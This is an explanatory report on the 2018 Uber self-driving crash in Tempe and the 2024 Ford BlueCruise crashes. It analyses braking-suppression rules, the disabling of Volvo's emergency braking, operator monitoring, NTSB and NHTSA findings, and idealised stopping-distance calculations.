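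Business Insider reported in 2018 on an internal email from the November before the crash, in which several of the engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

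The timing of the email suggests that a smoother ride may have been another motive. Two days earlier, Uber's product team had circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Employees told Business Insider that managers wanted a smooth ride to impress the company's new chief executive. One said that restricting the car to gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. But the email gives safety as the reason, and the timing does not prove that the document led to the email.

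The email also does not quite match the rule that the NTSB later described, which was a one-second hold followed by a further decision. The email refers to suppressing emergency actions altogether. Uber may have changed the rule between November and March, or the engineers may have summarised it loosely.

The safety argument for the hold has some merit. Ladkin thought that sparing the chief executive an uncomfortable test ride was a poor reason for it, but he accepted that frequent braking for imaginary hazards would probably cause rear-end collisions. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures show that the risk of rear-end collisions was real, but not that the hold reduced it, because the NTSB does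 not report how many of them followed sudden braking by the software.

That risk depends on whether another vehicle is following. Brad Templeton (2018), in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, suggested that a car could require more certainty before braking hard when another vehicle was close behind, and less when the road behind was empty. The Uber car had sensors covering every direction, so it could conceivably have used such a rule. The NTSB's description of action suppression includes no condition about following traffic.

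Templeton also argued that a prototype can leave emergencies to a competent safety driver, because an attentive person would notice a pedestrian in the road early and brake gently, long before an emergency stop was necessary. This is a fair defence of relying on an operator, but a weaker defence of delaying braking without an alert. A manufacturer that depends on a person to respond has little reason not to tell that person when the software detects an emergency, and Templeton himself found it hard to think of one.

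### Two common mistakes about the hold

The NTSB's final report states explicitly that the operator received no alert when action suppression started. The alert sounded a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be of practical use. Some accounts instead have it sounding when the hold began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published in November 2019, reported that the system suppressed braking for a second "while simultaneously alerting and handing control back" to the safety driver.

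The error makes the design look more reasonable than it was. An alert at the start of the hold would have given the operator one second to take over, which is still very little time. A 2018 analysis in The Conversation concluded that a warning at the moment when emergency braking became necessary would almost certainly come too late to prevent a crash, though it might make the crash less serious.

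Another widespread account, reported by MIT Technology Review and others, is that Uber had disabled emergency braking. It comes from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of 2018, which stated that the system had determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. The report cited Uber as saying that such manoeuvres were "not enabled" under computer control, and added that the system was not designed to alert the operator.

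The preliminary report warned that its contents might be corrected, and several details did change:

| Detail | Preliminary report (2018) | Final report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognised | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Braking that counted as an emergency | Above 6.5 m/s² | Above 7 m/s², or jerk above 5 m/s³ |
| Response | Emergency braking not enabled | One-second hold, then braking only if it would prevent the collision |
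| Alert to the operator | None in the design | After the hold, if the collision was unavoidable |

Under either description, the car did not brake hard in this crash. The difference matters for anyone learning from the design, because calling the function disabled suggests that someone should have left it on. The final report describes a working set of rules, with thresholds and a timer, that produced no emergency braking when the software applied it to a pedestrian.

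*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still repeats the older account. It lists as an NTSB finding that Uber had disabled its self-driving system's emergency braking, and cites the IEEE Spectrum article for it. But that article describes action suppression, and the only system it describes as disabled is Volvo's own automatic braking, which was separate from Uber's.

### How fast the car would have hit her

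The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what braking 1.2 seconds before impact could have achieved. The figures below are idealised calculations, not NTSB findings. They assume that the car starts at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second), that braking begins at once and builds steadily from zero, and that Herzberg is at the point of impact when the car arrives.

The car travelled nearly 19 metres during the hold and about 3.5 metres after it, or roughly 22 metres in all. To stop in that distance, it would have needed a constant deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². This was more than the software's limit of 7 m/s², but less than the average of 0.92 g, or about 9.0 m/s², that Tempe police determined the car could achieve there.

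While the deceleration is still building up at a constant jerk *j*, the car's speed *v* and the distance *x* it has covered after *t* seconds are:

v = v<sub>0</sub> − ½jt²

x = v<sub>0</sub>t − ⅙jt³

Here v<sub>0</sub> is the starting speed. With *j* at 5 m/s³, the car reaches Herzberg after about 1.23 seconds. By then it has lost 3.8 metres per second and is travelling at 15.5 metres per second, or about 35 mph. If braking reaches its maximum *a* before the impact, the remaining distance *d* gives the impact speed:

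v² = v<sub>1</sub>² − 2ad

where v<sub>1</sub> is the speed at which full braking begins. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. The car has then slowed to 18.1 metres per second with 15.6 metres left, and it hits her at 10.4 metres per second, or about 23 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Distance needed to stop |
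|---|---|---|
| What happened: one-second hold, then an alert | 39 mph (recorded) | – |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph | 40 m |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph | 30 m |
| Full grip of the road (0.92 g), reached in 0.2 seconds | about 5 mph | 23 m |

The original jerk limit would have prevented most of the benefit of braking immediately. Under that limit, deceleration reaches only about 6 m/s² by the time of impact, so it never hits the 7 m/s² cap. Raising the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ lowers the impact speed by about another 11 mph, nearly three times the reduction from braking immediately under the old limit. A moving car's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so an impact at 23 mph involves a little over a third of the energy of one at 39 mph.

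The assumed build-up time of 0.2 seconds is plausible for an emergency stop. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) cites 0.2 seconds for the emergency-braking phase in an automated car at 120 km/h, and another 0.17 seconds to sense that braking is needed. In the full-grip case, if braking starts a tenth of a second later, the car travels nearly 2 metres further at full speed and the impact speed rises from about 5 to about 14 mph.

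The car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for its turn. If the emergency braking had built up from there rather than from zero, the three impact speeds would fall to about 31, 22 and 3 mph. Herzberg was also walking. Under full-grip braking the car would have arrived about 0.8 seconds later than it did, by which time she could have covered another metre or so, and it might have missed her. Under the original jerk limit the car would have arrived only a few hundredths of a second later, so her movement would have made almost no difference.

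Other estimates differ mainly because of their assumptions. The Conversation calculated from the preliminary figures that the car had 25 metres left and needed about 20 for an emergency stop, so it could probably have avoided the crash. Under the final figures, the car also stops in time if the brakes reach full force immediately, taking just under 21 metres with 22 available. Adding two-tenths of a second for braking force to build up changes the result to a low-speed collision.

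The NTSB appears more pessimistic. It calculated that a driver could have stopped the car by braking fully no later than about 2 seconds before impact. It seems to have compared the time needed to stop, 2.1 seconds, with the time left before the collision. That comparison includes a safety margin, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point.

### Two rules that had to change together

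The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a developmental system, where engineers expect false alarms and missed objects. But it considered that the hold reduced safety, particularly when combined with the decision not to use emergency braking to lessen a crash. In its narrower formal finding, the NTSB concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risks of testing on public roads, but it did not condemn the hold itself.

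The calculation supports the NTSB's emphasis on the combination. If Uber had kept the hold but allowed braking to reduce severity, the software would have started braking 0.2 seconds before impact, and the jerk limit would have kept it from slowing the car by more than about 0.2 mph. If Uber had removed the hold but kept the rule against braking for mitigation, the software would have sounded the alert and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier. It still would not have braked hard, because 1.2 seconds before impact it could no longer prevent the collision within its limits. Uber would have had to change both rules to lower the impact speed even to 35 mph, and the jerk limit as well to lower it to 23 mph.

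The mitigation rule would have mattered more on its own in a crash with more warning. With a full second left after the hold, braking under the original jerk limit would have cut the impact speed by about 6 mph. The hold was most harmful when the software recognised a danger late, because it used up most of the remaining time. Late recognition was also to be expected from a perception system that Uber considered too unreliable for an immediate emergency stop.

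## The backups that were switched off in Tempe, and what was changed afterwards

Uber's braking rules did not allow its own software to make the most urgent stops. The Volvo XC90's factory-installed City Safety system might have made them. It combines forward collision warning with automatic emergency braking (AEB) and can detect pedestrians and cyclists. According to the NTSB, it could prevent or reduce the severity of collisions with them at speeds of up to 43 mph. The system worked whenever a person drove the car, but it switched off automatically when the operator engaged Uber's automated mode.

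### Why Volvo's braking was off

Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems were incompatible. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's. A radar can register another radar's signal as an echo of its own, and the car may then react to an object that isn't there. The companies also pointed to the brake module, which carries out braking commands. Volvo had not designed it to rank commands from two sources. If City Safety had called for full braking while Uber's planner called for a gentle slowdown, the module would have had no rule for choosing between them.

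A rule for choosing between the planner's commands and City Safety's is difficult to write. If the car always follows the harder braking command, it brakes for the false alarms of both systems. If it always follows the planner, City Safety cannot correct the planner's mistakes, which is the main reason for having it. Uber and Volvo later made the priority depend on the circumstances, but the NTSB does not record which circumstances gave priority to which system.

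By December 2018, nine months after the crash, the companies had dealt with both problems. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency, and City Safety now stayed on in automated mode. It is unclear how much work these changes took, or whether Uber had tried to make them before the crash.

Switching off City Safety broke no federal standard, because US rules did not require cars to have either function. The NTSB objected that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Unlike Uber's software, City Safety would also brake to make a collision less severe.

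### Volvo's simulation and the track test

Volvo simulated how its City Safety system would have responded in Tempe. It used video from the car's forward-facing cameras to create 20 versions of Elaine Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In every version she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the car's position and speed came from the crash data. The simulated system identified her as on a collision course at 50 metres, once she was fully within radar range and the camera's field of view. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and began emergency braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

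In the 17 successful versions, the slower car gave Herzberg time to walk out of its path, provided she kept a steady pace. In the real crash she looked over her shoulder towards the car about a second before impact, and someone who sees a car braking hard towards her might well stop.

A bigger limitation is that Volvo assumed ideal sensors in its simulation. Uber's software had failed to work out what Herzberg was and where she was going, and Volvo largely assumed that City Safety would do this correctly. The simulation is therefore better evidence about City Safety's braking rules than about its perception.

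Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. When City Safety would have started braking, the car was travelling at 43.2 to 43.8 mph, slightly above the system's stated limit. To hit at below 10 mph, the car would have had to slow by more than 33 mph, but the NTSB gives the system's maximum reduction as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. Rounding might explain why the speed was above the limit, and the car was already slowing for its turn, which might explain part of the extra reduction. Investigators did not discuss either mismatch.

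Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for motor insurers, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Tempe car's speed towards a motorised dummy crossing with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The test took place in the dark, according to *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided had Volvo XC90’s safety systems been active* (2018). The European safety programme Euro NCAP had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and that car avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph. Together with the simulation, these tests make it likely that City Safety would have made the impact much slower. They are weaker evidence that it would have prevented the crash.

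Most of City Safety's advantage in this crash would have come from braking hard as soon as it recognised the danger. It would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. A car at 43 mph travels about 4 metres in that time, which matters in a stop this tight. But in the idealised calculation, full braking from the moment Uber's software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 5 mph.

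### One person as the main safeguard

With City Safety off and Uber's own emergency braking restricted, the operator was the main safeguard. She had to watch the road and the software, log unusual events on a tablet and take over in an emergency, with no alert to prompt her.

When Uber hired the operator in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other monitored the car's path and logged events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The engineers' email about turning off hard braking dates from November 2017, so within a few months Uber had removed the second person from the car and left the remaining operator with more emergencies to handle. The NTSB found that the company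 had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

Brad Templeton argued in *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* (2018) that the second person had also worked as a kind of alarm, because someone watching the software's display could notice that it kept switching an object between labels and warn the driver. Uber removed that person without adding an audible alert for emergencies. Templeton suspected that the decision was rushed, but acknowledged he was speculating.

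Video from a camera facing the operator shows how ineffective this safeguard was by March 2018. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue as the crash but one lap earlier. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds.

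Her eyes were off the road, but what she was looking at is disputed. Her personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its data show no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

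Uber's supervisors could watch video from the cars, but rarely did unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its disciplinary rules listed phone use at the wheel as grounds for dismissal. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

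The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. It cited research that found people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator had spent 152 hours in automated mode, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*. An operator therefore has less and less reason to watch a prototype that copes well on most laps, even though its braking rules depend on her watching.

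The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the car's dashcam video, where she appears only about 2 seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 metres). That distance is an upper limit for an operator on an ordinary lap, because the officer was driving slowly and looking for a pedestrian.

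### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh. An internal audit had recommended an independent system that would brake automatically in common emergencies, according to the NTSB, and City Safety could now do this.

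| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking history | Not used after a label change | Used even after a label change |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No assigned goal | Crossing the road is a possible goal |
| Emergency detected | Braking held back for one second | No hold |
| Collision unavoidable | Alert and gradual slowdown | Emergency braking to reduce severity |
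| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and AEB | Off in automated mode | On |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Check on the operator's attention | Recorded video, rarely reviewed | Live monitoring, with a chime and a report to a supervisor |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber first shortened the one-second hold and tested the effect, then removed it. Some of the technical and operational differences in December were changes the company had already planned before the crash.

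At the NTSB's request, Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the new software on the sensor data from the Tempe crash. Uber reported that this version correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. According to Uber, the software predicted that she would cross the car's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the collision.

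That result is little evidence of which change mattered. The car could have stopped from that distance with an average deceleration of under 3 m/s², so the software would never have applied its emergency rules. The simulation therefore did not test the higher jerk limit, braking to reduce crash severity, or the removal of the hold. It may not have tested the new treatment of tracking history either, because if the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian and kept that label, there was no label change to trigger a reset.

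The old software could predict a mid-block crossing for someone it had consistently labelled as a pedestrian, so better classification might have been enough without any of the new rules. Uber had also changed how the software combined data from different sensors, and the September version contained other changes that the NTSB did not list. To separate these effects, Uber would have had to rerun the software on the same data after adding each change. It would also have needed to test the software on other crossings, since engineers may have had the Tempe crossing in mind when they revised it.

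In its simulation, Volvo tested a single system but assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber used real sensor data in its simulation but changed many parts of its software at once.

Uber also told investigators that removing the hold, together with its other changes, had not increased false alarms or hard braking for nonexistent hazards. False alarms were its reason for introducing the hold. But Uber's statement was about testing at up to 25 mph. Under the new limits, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph (calculated from the limits, not Uber's figures). At 45 mph, the software has to decide that an object is dangerous from about three times as far away, where a lidar places roughly a ninth as many points on the object, making it harder to classify. The software also has to predict the object's movement for about 3 seconds rather than 2.

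Braking for nothing also has different consequences when the vehicle behind is travelling at 45 mph, because that vehicle has more speed to lose. The one-mile loop also has fewer kinds of object than the 11.2-mile route in Tempe. Uber's statement is encouraging for slow testing on that loop, but it does not show that the company could have safely removed the hold in Tempe.

### The disagreement over the cause

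The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency did not mention the software's rules in its probable-cause statement, but in separate findings it criticised how Uber managed the software's limitations, the rule against braking in unavoidable crashes and the decision to switch off City Safety.

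The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) criticised Uber in August 2018 for turning off Volvo's system, and its chief research officer, David Zuby, thought Herzberg might have survived if it had been on (Claims Journal, 2018). That month, IIHS's *Status Report* (2018) presented the crash as an example of the hazards of testing unfinished self-driving cars on public roads. Two years later, IIHS (2020) used the crash to illustrate its argument that better sensors will not prevent most crashes unless engineers also program cars to avoid prediction and decision errors.

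Templeton accepted that a prototype may leave emergencies to a safety driver, but blamed Uber for training and managing those drivers poorly. A reader called Anthony replied in the comments that a car too unreliable to trust with emergency braking was probably not ready to drive itself on public roads. Uber could have let a person drive while the software recorded when it would have braked, which would have revealed the false alarms without any risk from them. Templeton answered that developers learn less from such tests, and that they are no safer than automated driving with competent supervision. The two disagreed about how well people can supervise an immature system, and Uber's record in Tempe favours Anthony's more pessimistic view.

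There are good reasons to hold the operator responsible. She knew that Uber prohibited phone use, her training had covered jaywalkers, and watching the road would probably have prevented the crash. But the NTSB described people as very poor at monitoring automation, and Uber had already caught other operators with their phones. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg agreed with the agency's conclusions but added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He noted that Volvo's system was, in hindsight, better able to detect a pedestrian in those conditions. For engineers, the design failures are the more useful part of the explanation, because they can leave an automatic brake switched on, while a rule that relies on an attentive operator does not keep the operator attentive.

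### The legal outcomes

Prosecutors treated the company and the operator separately. Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had previously worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. The Yavapai County Attorney wrote in a letter that her office had agreed to review the matter only to decide on charges (Polk, 2019). According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

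Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed the probation, the court could reclassify her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, NHPR reported. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she had been looking at or how much Uber's design had contributed to Herzberg's death.

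## Rules that ignore stationary vehicles at highway speed

The two Fords that crashed in early 2024 were customers' cars, unlike the prototype in Tempe, which had a paid operator. Both were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, which combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) with software that keeps the car centred in its lane. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), each hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. Ford's ACC does not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

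The first crash happened on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. A Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone hit the back of a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times Texas's legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Another driver had come upon the Honda shortly before the crash and changed lanes in time.

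Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E hit two stopped cars in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down there, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. The Mach-E struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out. The NTSB estimated the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment.

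### The 65 mph rule

The rule counts a vehicle as stationary only if the car's sensors have never detected it moving. It therefore covers a vehicle that had stopped before it came within range, as in San Antonio and Philadelphia, but not one that the sensors detected moving before it braked to a halt in a traffic jam.

According to Ford, the rule prevents false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, which the sensors can mistake for stopped vehicles. Radar alone has trouble telling a bridge from a stopped car, because on a straight road both approach at the same speed. Braking suddenly for one of these false alarms affects the traffic behind. Checking whether an object has previously moved is a sensible test, because bridges never move.

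The speed threshold is related to distance, because a faster car must start slowing from further away, and Ford said the software is more likely to pick the wrong target at long range. At a deceleration of 3 m/s², firm but ordinary braking, a car needs about 141 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 173 metres from 72 mph. The Mach-E's log recorded a vehicle ahead only when it was within 150 metres, so 65 mph is close to the highest speed from which the car could stop at that rate within the logged range. This calculation uses the published figures. Ford did not give it as the reason for the threshold, and the match may be a coincidence.

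The two US agencies describe the threshold slightly differently. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts it at 62 mph or above, almost exactly 100 km/h. Neither agency explains the difference, but both Mach-Es were traveling much faster than either figure.

Below the threshold, ACC can slow for a stationary vehicle, but only if the sensors identify it as a hazard. ACC may also fail to slow during a sudden lane change.

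Owners had no easy way to learn about the rule. The manual warned that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but it did not mention that above 65 mph ACC stops responding to stationary vehicles. Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph drivers could take their hands off the wheel while ACC ignored stopped vehicles. With hands on the wheel, BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph.

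An owner whose car has often slowed behind stopping traffic could reasonably but wrongly expect it to slow for a stopped vehicle on an otherwise empty motorway. NHTSA found that many owners had complained about ACC failing to slow for a stopped or slow-moving vehicle, often describing this as unexpected.

### Emergency braking and the lower bar for a warning

The 65 mph rule applied to ACC but not to automatic emergency braking (AEB). According to the manual, AEB could respond to moving or stationary vehicles at any speed from 3 mph to the car's maximum. But it braked only at the highest confidence grade, 5. Forward collision warning (FCW) had no such threshold and could warn of moving objects using radar alone.

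| Function | What it needed before responding to a stationary vehicle | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | Speed no higher than 65 mph, and a detected hazard | Did not brake | Did not brake |
| AEB | Confidence of 5 out of 5 | Software did not request it | Software did not request it |
| FCW | Less certainty than AEB, with no confidence threshold | No data | Software requested it in the last 0.2 seconds |

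Ford did not expect AEB to fill the gap that ACC left, although on paper it did. The company told the NTSB that at high speed in the dark, it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake. The manual listed night-time conditions among the things that could degrade performance, but the NTSB found its information on AEB somewhat conflicting. ACC would not brake for a stopped car above 65 mph, so at night a driver above that speed could not count on either system to brake and might get only a warning.

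Safety ratings did not reveal this. The Mach-E did well in independent tests of approaching a stopped car, but the fastest of these ran at about 50 mph, and the US tests of AEB ran at 25 mph. A federal standard due to apply to most new vehicles from 2029 covers higher speeds. American testers do not rate ACC. The European programme Euro NCAP began to do so in 2024. Its current tests, which it has not run on the Mach-E, include approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph, so at least one major tester thinks ACC should handle this situation.

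### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The table shows what the Philadelphia car's main BlueCruise module stored about the vehicle directly ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead | Distance | Sideways position | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Moving | 71 m | 4.65 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.8 | Moving | 71 m | 5.05 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | – | – | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary | 15 m | 0.45 m to the left | 0 |
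| 0.2 | Stationary | 8 m | 0.75 m to the left | 0 |
| 0 | Stationary | 0 m | 0.95 m to the left | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Two seconds before impact the Mach-E was about 64 metres from the Elantra, which puts the Genesis in the next lane and slightly beyond the Elantra. The software was therefore still following a car that had already passed the hazard. It then reported no vehicle for six consecutive readings. The raw data labels those readings "moving", but that is the default value when no vehicle is reported.

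A camera image saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres ahead in the Mach-E's lane, with what looks like a person beside it. Investigators could make out the car even though the image is only 120 by 160 pixels. According to the log, the camera system never detected a threat. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar, and that a radar signal alone may not have been enough for the software to trigger emergency braking.

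The log covers only the vehicle that the software had selected as directly ahead, so a sensor could have registered the Elantra earlier without the log showing it. Two seconds of data are also too little to show when the Genesis changed lanes or how long it had hidden the stopped cars from the Mach-E.

How late was the detection? The NTSB estimates stopping distances by assuming a deceleration of 1 g (9.81 m/s²) and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take effect. The distance *d* needed to stop from speed *v* is then:

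d = 0.2v + v² / 2g

At 72 mph (32.2 metres per second), the stopping distance is 6.4 metres plus 52.8 metres, or about 59 metres. The car was that far from the Elantra about 1.8 seconds before impact, when the software was still logging the Genesis. The same method gives the impact speed for later braking.

| Distance left when AEB is triggered | Approximate time before impact | Impact speed from 72 mph |
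|---|---|---|
| 59 m | 1.8 s | Stops just in time |
| 51 m | 1.6 s | about 28 mph |
| 32 m | 1.0 s | about 52 mph |
| 15 m (as logged) | 0.4 s | about 66 mph |

Full braking at the moment of detection would have reduced the impact speed by only about 6 mph. The software requested a warning even later, when nobody had time to react.

The high confidence threshold for AEB probably made no difference here. The software gave the Elantra a confidence of 0 even at 8 metres, so AEB would not have braked even if Ford had set the threshold at 1. It is not entirely clear what this number measures. The NTSB calls it a detection confidence in one place and elsewhere writes of low confidence that the vehicle was a threat. The second description fits better, because the Genesis also scored 0 although the software was following it.

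### Would the cars have braked without the rule?

Both cars were travelling faster than 65 mph towards vehicles that had already stopped, so under the rule ACC could not respond in either crash. The evidence is not enough to conclude that the rule caused the crashes, and it differs between the two.

In Philadelphia, removing the rule would have changed nothing in the last two seconds, except perhaps for slight braking in the final 0.4 seconds, because ACC could not brake for a car that the software had not detected. Earlier braking is harder to rule out, because there is no record of what the sensors registered before then. The NTSB calculated that the Elantra would have been visible from about 160 metres if no other vehicle was in the way. If ACC had begun braking there at 3 m/s², the car would have slowed to about 20 mph by the time it reached the Elantra. But the Genesis was somewhere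 ahead for part of that distance, and the software later failed to report the Elantra when it was a third as far away.

Better perception alone might not have prevented the crash either. If the software had recognised the Elantra at 100 metres with a confidence of 4, the 65 mph rule would have stopped ACC from braking, and the confidence threshold would have stopped AEB from braking. The car could have warned the driver earlier, but she was drunk and probably looking at her phone.

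The rule is more likely to have mattered in the San Antonio crash. The road gave a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the car's speed, and the NTSB concluded that no vehicle directly ahead had moved aside and suddenly revealed it. If ACC had started braking 150 metres away, again at 3 m/s², it would have cut the impact speed from 75 to about 33 mph. According to a study cited by the NTSB, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

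However, all of this assumes that the sensors detected the Honda, which is unknown because the BlueCruise data are missing. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented the recording, although police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. The NTSB listed the system's inability "to detect and respond to" the Honda as a contributing factor. There is strong evidence that the system failed to respond, because two other modules show that the software never requested AEB. The evidence that it failed to detect the Honda is weaker, because those modules would show the same thing if the software had detected it with a confidence of 4.

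NHTSA's investigation covers many more cars but has the same difficulty. Ford told the agency that about 2.5 million of its vehicles had a form of partial automation covered by the inquiry. NHTSA used company records, crash reports and owners' complaints to identify 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash. It found four collisions, besides the two fatal ones, in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. It also identified a trend of complaints among the other reports that ACC had not slowed for a vehicle ahead, so the driver had to brake hard or the collision-avoidance system intervened.

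A driver cannot feel the difference between a rule that ignores a stopped car and perception that misses it. The rule does not cover slow-moving vehicles, so the complaints about those must have another explanation. NHTSA did not break the complaints down by speed. If the rule were the main cause, a breakdown should show failures to slow for stopped vehicles becoming much more common just above the rule's speed threshold.

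At the posted 45 mph, the rule would not have applied in the Philadelphia crash, and the car would have needed about 25 metres to stop instead of 59. The NTSB concluded that automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. Ford offered Intelligent ACC, which adjusts the cruising speed to posted limits, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that it was off because the car was travelling about 27 mph over the limit.

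If Intelligent ACC had been on at its most permissive setting, the car would have been traveling at 65 mph. At that speed, ACC could have braked for a stationary vehicle under the NTSB's description of the rule's threshold, but not under NHTSA's.

### A glance that restarted the clock

Neither ACC nor AEB could be relied on to brake for a stopped car at these speeds, so the driver's attention mattered more. Ford monitored it with a camera on the steering column. Software estimated where the driver was looking, and an action rule triggered alerts based on that estimate. If the driver looked away from the road for five straight seconds, the car gave a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still did not look back at the road, the alerts became more urgent and the car eventually braked.

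The weakness was that a single 0.2-second glance at the road was normally enough to restart the five-second timer. A driver could look away about 96% of the time and never receive an alert, as long as each long look away ended with such a glance. As with the reset in the Tempe car, one brief reading erased the record of what had come before.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at:

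- the screen for 1.4 seconds, then the road for 0.4
- the screen for 1.6 seconds, then the road for 0.4
- the screen for 1.0 second, then the road for the final 0.2

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. (One passage of the NTSB's report gives his total time looking at the road as at most 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single glance.) Throughout those five seconds, the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence and gave no alert. The gaze estimates appear to have been good, since investigators relied on them to establish where he was looking, but the rules applied to them produced the wrong rating.

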